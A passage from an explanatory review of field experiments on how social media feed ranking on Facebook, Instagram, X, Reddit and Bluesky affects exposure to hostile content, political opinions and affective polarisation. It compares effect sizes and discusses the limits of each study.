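### Exposure and attitudes

All these audits measure what a feed shows, and automated accounts cannot be used to test whether it changes people's opinions. A person can scroll past an insult, laugh at it or think less of whoever wrote it. A few striking posts may also matter more than the average of everything else, so two feeds with the same share of hostile posts could affect their readers quite differently.

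Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on readers, but they asked about each tweet immediately, just after drawing readers' attention to the subject. The 0.17 standard deviation drop in feelings about the other side might fade within hours or build up over years of daily use, and feeds collected at a single moment can't show which.

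## Experiments that turn ranking, resharing or the whole platform off

To find out whether a feed changes its readers, researchers have to alter real people's feeds and survey them afterwards. The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the November 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran them with outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Meta paid for the research but could not block publication. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, registered their plans in advance and were not paid.

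### Three altered feeds

Three of the experiments each changed one feature of the feed for three months and left a randomly chosen comparison group with the usual ranked feed.

Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the chronological feed on Facebook had almost half the share of uvncivil posts, but its share of posts from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. It also had more political content. People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and some used TikTok and YouTube more.

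The drop in incivility agrees with what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. If turning ranking off nearly halves the share of uncivil posts, ranking had nearly doubled it.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. The participants came from a pool of 193,880 users, the 1.3% of those invited by Meta who agreed to take part. People without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about current events, at least within the sample, so reshares had apparently given them useful news as well as unreliable stories. Removing reshares cut time on Facebook by only about 5%. The group without them spent 64% more time there than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the comparison group.

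Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers divide people. For half of 23,377 Facebook users, they pushed down all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, whether or not the posts were about politics. Participants in the comparison group saw an average of 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Those with the altered feed saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Sources without a clear leaning filled more of the freed space than sources from the other side did.

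The table shows how each change affected the political mix of the Facebook feed.

| Feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

None of the three experiments found a significant change in affective polarisation or in people's positions on political issues. The samples were large enough to make these null results informative. Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as strong conservatives or people who saw a lot of political posts, and none of their 272 estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

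One likely reason for these results is that most people see little politics on Facebook. About 7% of the median user's feed was political. In the comparison group of the like-minded experiment, uncivil posts made up about 3% of what people saw, or roughly eight posts a day. Halving that share would remove about four uncivil posts a day, and people were also hearing about the election from television, friends and family.

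Frances Haugen, a critic of Facebook, had suggested two years earlier that a chronological feed could improve it, but Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concludes that such feeds may not improve social media. In this experiment, a chronological feed made Facebook more civil but less reliable, and did not make users less hostile to the other party within three months.

In the same project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election and found no detectable effect on polarisation (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

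### Facebook's emergency measures

An experiment that alters the feed compares it with the usual one, so the result depends on what the usual feed was like at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiments to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March 2021.

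Guess and colleagues found that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise it to about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), which is 22% below the chronological feed's share.

This calculation is rough. The experiment began on 24 September and the emergency changes affected only its later part, so they can't have lowered the average for the whole period by the full 24%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. But false claims about the election may have surged in November, in which case 24% understates the measures' effect. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

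The objection bears less directly on polarisation, because Bagchi and colleagues measured how often users viewed news, not their attitudes. An ordinary ranked feed would probably have contained more falsehoods, and switching away from it might have had a larger effect on attitudes, but they could not show that it would have.

In response to the criticism, the original researchers agreed that their results applied only to the ranking Facebook used at the time, but maintained that their broader conclusions still stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They also noted that their paper had warned that changes to the algorithm could affect how its results were interpreted.

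Meta told the editor of *Science*, which published both papers, that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor whom the project had appointed to observe its work, told the editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much among themselves.

Wagner had already described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and warned that it should not become the model for such research. He considered the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. The academics could analyse the results freely, but only for the questions and feeds that Meta had agreed to test.

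Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a company could clean up its feed because it knows researchers are watching, and they want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms. They offer no evidence that Meta cleaned up its feed for this reason in 2020, and fear of unrest after the election is enough to explain the emergency measures.

### Removing known sources of falsehood

In July 2026 the Meta project published another experiment from the same election, led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley. According to an article by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney, the researchers took nearly 16,000 Facebook and Instagram users and, for three months, removed posts from the feeds of half of them if the source had been caught spreading falsehoods at least twice by Meta's fact-checkers. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%,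 but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, including polarisation, trust in media and belief in false claims.

The change removed only about three of the 250 posts that Facebook users saw each day, and the comparison group was again using a feed that Facebook had already cleaned up with its emergency measures. An experiment that removes so few posts is weak evidence of what would happen if a platform changed the whole order of the feed.

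Exposure was also very uneven. The median Facebook user got 1.1% of their posts from these sources, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content. The researchers found no effect on the heaviest consumers either, although their estimates for that group were less precise. Rizoiu is mainly concerned about content that fact-checkers never caught. In an earlier study of posts about Covid vaccines, unflagged misleading material had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the flagged material.

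Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and all the measurements relied on the company's own systems. Nobody could repeat the experiment in the United States now, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in 2025.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who were already used to the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the ranked feed to people who were not used to it, on X in the summer of 2023. X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. They recruited people through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Their main sample was 4,965 active American users who completed surveys before and after.

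Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people used the ranked feed, X's default, and 1,206 used the chronological one. Some in each group had to switch feeds, and the rest kept the same feed. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that turned ranking on and one that turned it off.

| Feed before the experiment | Feed during it | Thought the investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Followed a conservative account |
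|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

People who switched ranking on moved towards conservative positions on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, the war in Ukraine and which issues mattered most, such as immigration and crime. Across all questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would make someone in the middle of the population more conservative than about 55% of it.

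Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, even though about three times as many people took part in that part of the study. Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The researchers combined it with party loyalty in a single index, which moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations in both cases.

After seven weeks, people who had switched ranking on held roughly the same views as those who had used the ranked feed all along. This would be expected if ranking changes opinions within weeks and the change lasts.

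This shift to the right may have moved Republicans' and Democrats' opinions further apart, even though their feelings about each other did not change. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The sample was too small to test differences between the parties reliably, and Gauthier and colleagues did not report the distance between the parties' opinions.

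### What the ranked feed contained

Some participants, 784 at the start and 599 at the end, agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. Entertainment made up 52% of the ranked feed and 42% of the chronological one. The table lists the differences in more political content, as a share of all posts in each feed.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
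|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| By political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| By news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Out of every 100 posts, the ranked feed had two or three extra conservative posts, one extra liberal post and about 15 fewer posts from news outlets. The tilt to the right was therefore small compared with the loss of news. People's opinions may have changed because they saw more conservative activists, or because they saw fewer news reports that might have contradicted them. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

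Posts in the ranked feed also had more likes, about 13,200 on average compared with 2,800. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which happened to be conservative content at that time and place. On this view, the same kind of ranking could push opinion to the left in another country. The experiment took place about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since replaced the ranking system, so the direction of the effect may have changed on X too.

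### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching ranking off did nothing because users still follow accounts they found while it was on. The ranked feed shows users posts by conservative activists, and some users follow those activists. When these users return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts.

The evidence comes from 2,387 participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, the people who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had never switched. Among people who began on the ranked feed, switching ranking off made no significant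 difference to the kinds of accounts they followed.

This is good evidence that ranking changes whom people follow, but weaker evidence that the new accounts changed their opinions, because people whose views have already moved right may seek out conservative accounts. The difference in follows was also small. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched ranking on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Some who already followed such accounts may have added more, but the new follows seem unlikely to explain the whole effect on opinions. Many people may have kept the opinions they formed while using the ranked feed.

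### Who chose the chronological feed

The difference between the effects of turning ranking on and turning it off depends on comparing two unlike groups, because the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed had deliberately turned off X's default. Within each group, people were randomly assigned to switch feeds or stay, so each half of the study is a sound experiment.

They were slightly older than the others, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers weighted participants so that the two groups matched on these characteristics, and the results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, however. People who like to control what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it. In that case, ranking could have a large effect on them and little effect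 on anyone else, and the null result for switching it off would not be due to lasting effects.

These 1,206 people were also not new to X. Some had probably used the ranked feed before, so the study may understate the effect of first encountering it.

### Paying people to leave

People who leave a platform stop seeing both its ranked feed and the accounts they follow there. If the effects of ranking persist through those accounts after ranking is turned off, experiments in which people leave the platform should reveal more of those effects than experiments that only change the feed.

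In the first large test, researchers paid some of 2,897 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to the summary in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), an overall index of political polarisation fell among those who left. Their opinions on political issues became less polarised by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

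The 2020 experiment was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay off for one week, so the two groups differed for five weeks. Most people kept to the agreement, and the payment cut the share who used the platform on a given day by about 83%.

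| Effect of leaving in 2020 | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.031 s.d. | −0.030 s.d. |
| Polarisation on issues | No significant change | No significant change |
| Political participation, mostly online | −0.167 s.d. | −0.090 s.d. |
| Turnout | No significant change | No significant change |

Neither effect on affective polarisation was significant after a correction for the number of outcomes. Allcott and colleagues describe both as close to zero and small compared with the long-term trend. However, affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so a real reduction of 0.031 would undo about a year and a half of growth. The data are consistent with no effect, a reduction of that size or one twice as large.

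The 2018 and 2020 results on political issues may differ because the 2020 presidential campaign exposed people to politics whether or not they used Facebook. The two surveys also asked about different issues.

Leaving Facebook may have affected votes. Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, and the average fell by 0.026 among those who left. That is the same change as if 1.3% of them had switched from Trump to Biden. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but it narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The small change in opinions of Trump would also have predicted a shift in votes less than a third as large. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on votes.

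Another result may help explain why a shift like this might not appear as a change in polarisation. Leaving Facebook increased polarisation on issues among strong Democrats and may have reduced it among strong Republicans. Both changes would occur if everyone's opinions moved somewhat to the left, since Democrats would move away from the other party and Republicans towards it. The average polarisation of the two groups would then hardly change. A rightward pull from Facebook would be in the same direction as the effect on X, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

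These experiments remove far more than ranking. People who leave Facebook also lose messages in groups, advertisements and news from friends, and they do something else with the time. In 2020, those who left spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, including Twitter and YouTube, which rank their feeds too. They also became less well informed about the news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, in which people who left also knew less about the news but felt slightly better.

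Gauthier and colleagues see the deactivation experiments as support for their explanation, since leaving the platform appears to have had political effects while changing the feed had none. This support is thin because only the 2018 experiment found a clear effect on polarisation, and the larger one two years later did not replicate it.

### Effects that outlast the ranking

An experiment that turns ranking off measures how much of ranking's effect disappears before the final survey. This can be much less than the effect built up over the years.

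If years of ranked posts had widened the average user's thermometer gap by 6 points, and this extra gap shrank by 5% a month once ranking stopped, 5.1 points of it would remain after three months. A three-month experiment would measure an improvement of only 0.9 points, although ranking had widened the gap by 6. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the measured effect would be 0.03 standard deviations and the full effect 0.2. If the extra gap never shrank, the experiment would find no effect.

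Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not capture the effects of years on Facebook. They also warn that seeing fewer like-minded posts might reduce polarisation by less than seeing more of them would increase it. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction, because an increase might have made people more extreme.

But a theory that the damage is already done and permanent would fit any null result, so it needs support from other evidence. Nyhan and colleagues looked for larger effects among people who had joined Facebook more recently and found no sign of a difference. The X experiment supports lasting effects on opinions about policy and news, but it found no change in affective polarisation when people switched ranking on, which lasting effects can't explain.

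Seven weeks may be too short to change people's feelings about the parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these feelings are harder to change quickly than opinions about current events. A separate experiment did change them, however, by moving hostile posts up or down within X's ranked feed. A stronger test of ranking itself would follow new users for several years, some with a ranked feed and some with a chronological one.

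### Changes to a whole platform

Even in an experiment that lasted for years, participants would still read posts written for everyone else's ranked feed, a problem Narayanan raised. Iyer notes that the chronological-feed study lists this as one possible reason it found no effect. Only about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users took part in the Facebook half of that study.

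The size of the error depends on how much ranking influences what people post. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile when ranking rewards hostility, and only 6% would be without ranking. Ranking also doubles the hostile share of the feed, to 20%. If one person switches to a chronological feed, the hostile share of what they see falls from 20% to 10%. If the whole platform switches and people adapt what they post, it falls to 6%, a further drop of 4 percentage points that an experiment on individuals would not measure.

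The missing effect need not be harmful, or even in the same direction. If every Facebook user had a chronological feed, authors might post much more often to stay near the top, and political campaigns could flood the feed. People might also spend much less time on Facebook and move to platforms with more aggressive ranking. Participants in the chronological-feed experiment turned to TikTok and YouTube, which suggests this could happen, but the experiment could not show what friends, newspapers and parties would do if everyone had a chronological feed.

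Deactivation experiments have the same problem. Allcott and colleagues point out that removing Facebook or Instagram entirely could change how people get information and what news outlets cover.

Researchers can look for platform-wide effects by studying what happens after a company changes its ranking for everyone, as Germano and colleagues did with Facebook's 2018 formula. But such studies have no random comparison group, so the effects of the change are hard to separate from those of an election or a war around the same time. A platform could instead change the feed only in some towns, so that most of a person's local friends would switch at the same time. That would capture more of the influence people have on each other, though national politicians and newspapers would still be writing for audiences in both groups of towns.

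## Experiments that rank posts by something other than engagement

Switching off ranking or removing reshares is an indirect way to reduce hostility, because it changes hundreds of posts to affect a few hostile ones. More recently, researchers have tested rankings based on whether posts are hostile or conciliatory. Some of these have changed how people feel about the two parties, though only by a point or two on the feeling thermometer.

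### Changing a feed from inside the browser

When someone opens X in a web browser, X's servers send the page a batch of posts ranked by X's algorithm. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can intercept the batch before the page displays it. In these experiments, the extension sends the posts to the researchers' server, which scores their text with a language model or another classifier, reorders them and sends them back for the page to display as usual.

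The researchers need the user's consent but not the platform's help. They don't need to know the platform's ranking weights, because they start from posts its ranking has already chosen. This limits them, since an extension can move a post within a batch but can't see everything the platform could have shown. To add posts, researchers have to collect their own.

Scoring posts takes time, and people might use a slower feed less, whatever it contains. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report that their extension delayed the feed by about three seconds when a participant first opened it. They gave the comparison groups the same delay, so it can't explain any difference between the groups.

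### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Piccardi's team ran its experiment on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and published the results in *Science* in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes: dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to working across party lines, social distrust, a wish to keep the other side at a distance, and a biased reading of political facts. The extension moved only posts with at least four of these signs, which made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

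The 1,256 people who finished the study each took part in one of two parallel experiments. All used their normal feed for three days. For the next seven days, the first experiment pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. The second added hostile posts to some participants' feeds, using posts from other participants' feeds that matched the recipient's own politics. Each experiment had a randomly chosen comparison group whose feeds stayed the same.

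| Compared with the unaltered feed | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Margin of error | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger while using X | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
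| Sadness while using X | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Both effects on warmth after the experiment were only just statistically significant, with margins of error running from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Together they are stronger evidence than either result alone, because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so probably few of them gave answers they thought the researchers wanted.

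The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues asked about warmth only once after the experiment ended, on the following day, so nobody knows how long that change lasted.

This experiment may have found an effect where Meta's found none because it removed more hostility. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile by the team's definition, and the first experiment removed about 15 of those. The chronological feed on Facebook removed only about four uncivil posts a day. The comparison is rough because the two definitions of hostility differ, but part of the gap arose because Piccardi's team accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. The average feed was 32% political.

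Neither experiment significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared posts, but the results don't rule out a drop in engagement. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group, and the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

An exploratory analysis found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If this holds generally on X, engagement ranking may spread hostile posts mainly because they are political.

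### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings at once. Three came from a competition in which other researchers proposed alternatives to engagement ranking and a panel of academics judged the entries. The team added two of its own, which used software and some funding from Google's Jigsaw unit. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people randomly assigned to one of the five, while a comparison group kept the platforms' usual rankings. The sample was 9,386 people.

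The two rankings chosen by the organisers only reordered posts and comments. *Uprank Bridging* favoured qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as scored by Jigsaw's classifiers. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also took off points for undesirable qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" seems to cover rhetoric such as scapegoating and moral outrage. Suppose a well-argued but furious post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, while a mild, forgettable one scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranking puts the furious post first, 0.6 to 0.3. The second puts the mild post first, 0.2 to 0.1. Both rankings moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50.

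The three competition entries brought in new posts. *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with others that both parties' supporters might like, which makes it a form of bridging-based ranking. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both, and its lower score determined its priority. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

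*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that might surprise partisans, such as ones about Texas producing more solar energy than California or a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 outlets that the rating services NewsGuard and Ad Fontes considered reliable. It matched stories to topics the user had seen before and drew half of them from moderate outlets, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right. These stories made up at most 15% of the feed.

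The table shows the effects of each ranking. An asterisk marks results that were significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (s.d.) | Reported experience (s.d.) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
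| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

With all five rankings combined, affective polarisation fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the average gap between the parties was about 40 points, and the rankings narrowed it by 1.5 points, which was significant only at the looser 10% level. People seem to have warmed slightly towards the other party and cooled towards their own by about the same amount.

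General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The five rankings and eight survey outcomes produced 40 results. Five were significant at the 5% level, and about two would be expected to be by chance.

Two of the rankings individually produced statistically significant reductions in polarisation, but this doesn't show that they work better than the other three. All five estimates point in the same direction, and the differences between them are small compared with their margins of error. It is also unclear how *Add News* reduced polarisation, because the people who received it did not become better informed.

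### What the rankings cost

Stray's team reports that participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They conclude that a less divisive ranking need not conflict with a platform's business. But the increase on X may be overstated. Their tables show the same changes in time for all five rankings combined as for the two Jigsaw-based rankings combined, so these figures may describe only those two. A simple average of the five separate results for X is 0.13 minutes a day.

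The effect on a platform's business probably depends on what the new ranking removes. In an earlier experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts. Stray's team cites this as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. A platform that removed it might therefore lose some activity.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences under the new rankings. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Both filled part of the feed with posts from accounts the user did not follow, but *Diverse Approval* did the same without a significant fall, so strangers' posts can't be the whole explanation.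 Bad news and challenges to people's assumptions may also be unpleasant to read.

### How far the results extend

The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. Many presumably still saw the usual rankings on their phones. This probably made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform changed its ranking everywhere.

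The rankings had also been running for less time than the experiment's length suggests. Three of them started in October, and the last survey was in January, after three to four months of altered feeds. The estimates also use a survey from the week before the election, when those three rankings had been running on Facebook for about two weeks at most.

The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, but only 17,095 installed the extension. Of those, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But those who stayed may not resemble ordinary users. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 62% of the sample, although this may not matter much, because polarisation fell by a similar amount among everyone else.

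### Three feeds built from scratch

Bluesky, a smaller platform that resembles X, lets anyone write a ranking and offer it to users as a custom feed. Researchers can therefore control the whole ranking instead of rearranging posts that a platform has already chosen. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), a team led by William Brady of Northwestern University built three feeds. They recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users and randomly assigned each to one feed for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election.

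One feed was chronological. Another imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, showing popular posts similar to those the user had liked. The third, called "diversified extremity", also favoured engaging posts, but it ranked political posts lower if they were likely to be toxic or came from people who had posted more than five times that day, and higher if a classifier rated them as constructive.

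In a trial run, the team scored posts for this third feed as follows:

score = (0.965 × toxicity + 1.02 × constructiveness) ÷ (toxicity + constructiveness) × ln(likes)

Toxicity and constructiveness are probabilities from Jigsaw's classifiers. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps a few very popular posts from dominating. A purely constructive post scores 1.02 × ln(likes) and a purely toxic one scores 0.965 × ln(likes), so a toxic post needs about 1,480 likes to match a constructive post with 1,000. Even this mild penalty reduced the number of toxic posts in the top 250 from about 11 to 7, which is close to their share of all posts on Bluesky.

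Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-ranked feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% may apply to moral outrage. The team wrote the engagement ranking, so these figures show what such a ranking can do on Bluesky but don't measure how much any large platform amplifies outrage.

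The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-ranked one, but also slightly less constructive content, although the researchers had designed it to promote such posts. They suggest two reasons. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking amplified. The people who posted most often also wrote a disproportionate share of the constructive content, so limiting them removed reasoned arguments along with toxic ones.

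### What people thought other users were like

Brady's team studied whether an angry feed makes people misjudge everyone else. It did in one respect. Compared with people who had the chronological feed, those with the engagement-ranked feed thought their own side disliked the other side more, particularly after the election.

Other results contradicted the team's expectations. Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points. People with the engagement-ranked feed overestimated it by about four points less, even though their feeds contained more toxicity. They also thought other users were about five points less tolerant of toxic political posts, on a 100-point scale. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that users who see people arguing with a toxic post may conclude that the community disapproves of it.

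The engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. After the election, participants with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked feed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce toxicity, but Bluesky's users may dislike engagement ranking more than most people do, because they lean left and many had joined a platform whose default feed is chronological.

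The experiment was too small to provide much evidence about affective polarisation. In the referee reports on *Redesigning algorithms*, one reviewer warned that the planned sample could detect effects of about 0.10 standard deviations, but effects in similar studies were much smaller. The team then made perceptions of the two parties' hostility a main outcome and treated participants' own hostility as exploratory. A referee summarising the later draft wrote that the chronological feed also reduced users' own animosity, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm this.

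### The effect sizes side by side

Stray's team compares its results with those of two other studies. In an experiment by Levy (2021), people subscribed to news outlets that challenged their politics. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) reviewed many attempts to reduce polarisation, most of which lasted a single session.

| Change | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
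| Hostile posts added on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
| Five new rankings combined (Stray and colleagues) | Gap between parties 1.5 points narrower |
| News from the other side (Levy) | Gap about 1 point narrower |
| Leaving Facebook in 2020 (Allcott and colleagues) | Fall of 0.031 s.d., not significant |
| Mostly single-session exercises (Holliday and colleagues) | Average shift of 5.4 points |

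The results in the first and third rows differ more than they appear to. Piccardi's team measured only warmth towards the other party, which accounts for roughly half of the 1.5 points in Stray's experiment. On warmth alone, the figures are about 2.1 points for Piccardi's experiment and 0.7 for Stray's. The difference is plausible, since Piccardi's participants used X in their browsers every day and saw a lot of political content.

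The single-session exercises had the largest effect, but Holliday and colleagues doubt that the effect lasts or that anyone could deliver such exercises to a whole population. A platform, however, can apply a new ranking to all its users and keep it running. A change of 1.5 points would undo about two and a half years of growth in affective polarisation in the United States, but it would close less than 4% of the average gap in Stray's sample.

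Short experiments on simulated platforms have found smaller effects. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations that kept people in a filter bubble on a simulated version of YouTube, and found limited effects on polarisation. Stray's team warns that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones, where people choose what to follow and return every day.

The experiment by Piccardi's team is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, and that a ranking can reduce the effect. But none of these effects measures how much polarisation engagement ranking has caused. The team removed 91% of the most hostile posts, including many that would also appear in a chronological feed. A platform could have a useful remedy even if its ranking caused only a small part of the problem.

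### Who decides what a feed promotes

Any ranking of this kind depends on someone's judgement of what counts as hostile or constructive. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself", only reducing the influence of extreme users. But the ranking also penalised political posts that a classifier rated as toxic, which is a decision about content. The team originally called the feed "representative" but renamed it after referees objected that it was designed to be less toxic than a representative sample.

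Such decisions can affect legitimate political speech. One post that Brady's classifiers labelled both constructive and outraged called for an investigation into Florida's use of emergency resources to relocate migrants, and described their treatment as morally disturbing. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* would lower the score of a post like this for its outrage. *Challenging Stereotypes* filtered out conspiratorial posts, which its instructions to the language model defined as including posts that reflect "a lack of social trust". Accurate reporting on corruption could easily fit that description.

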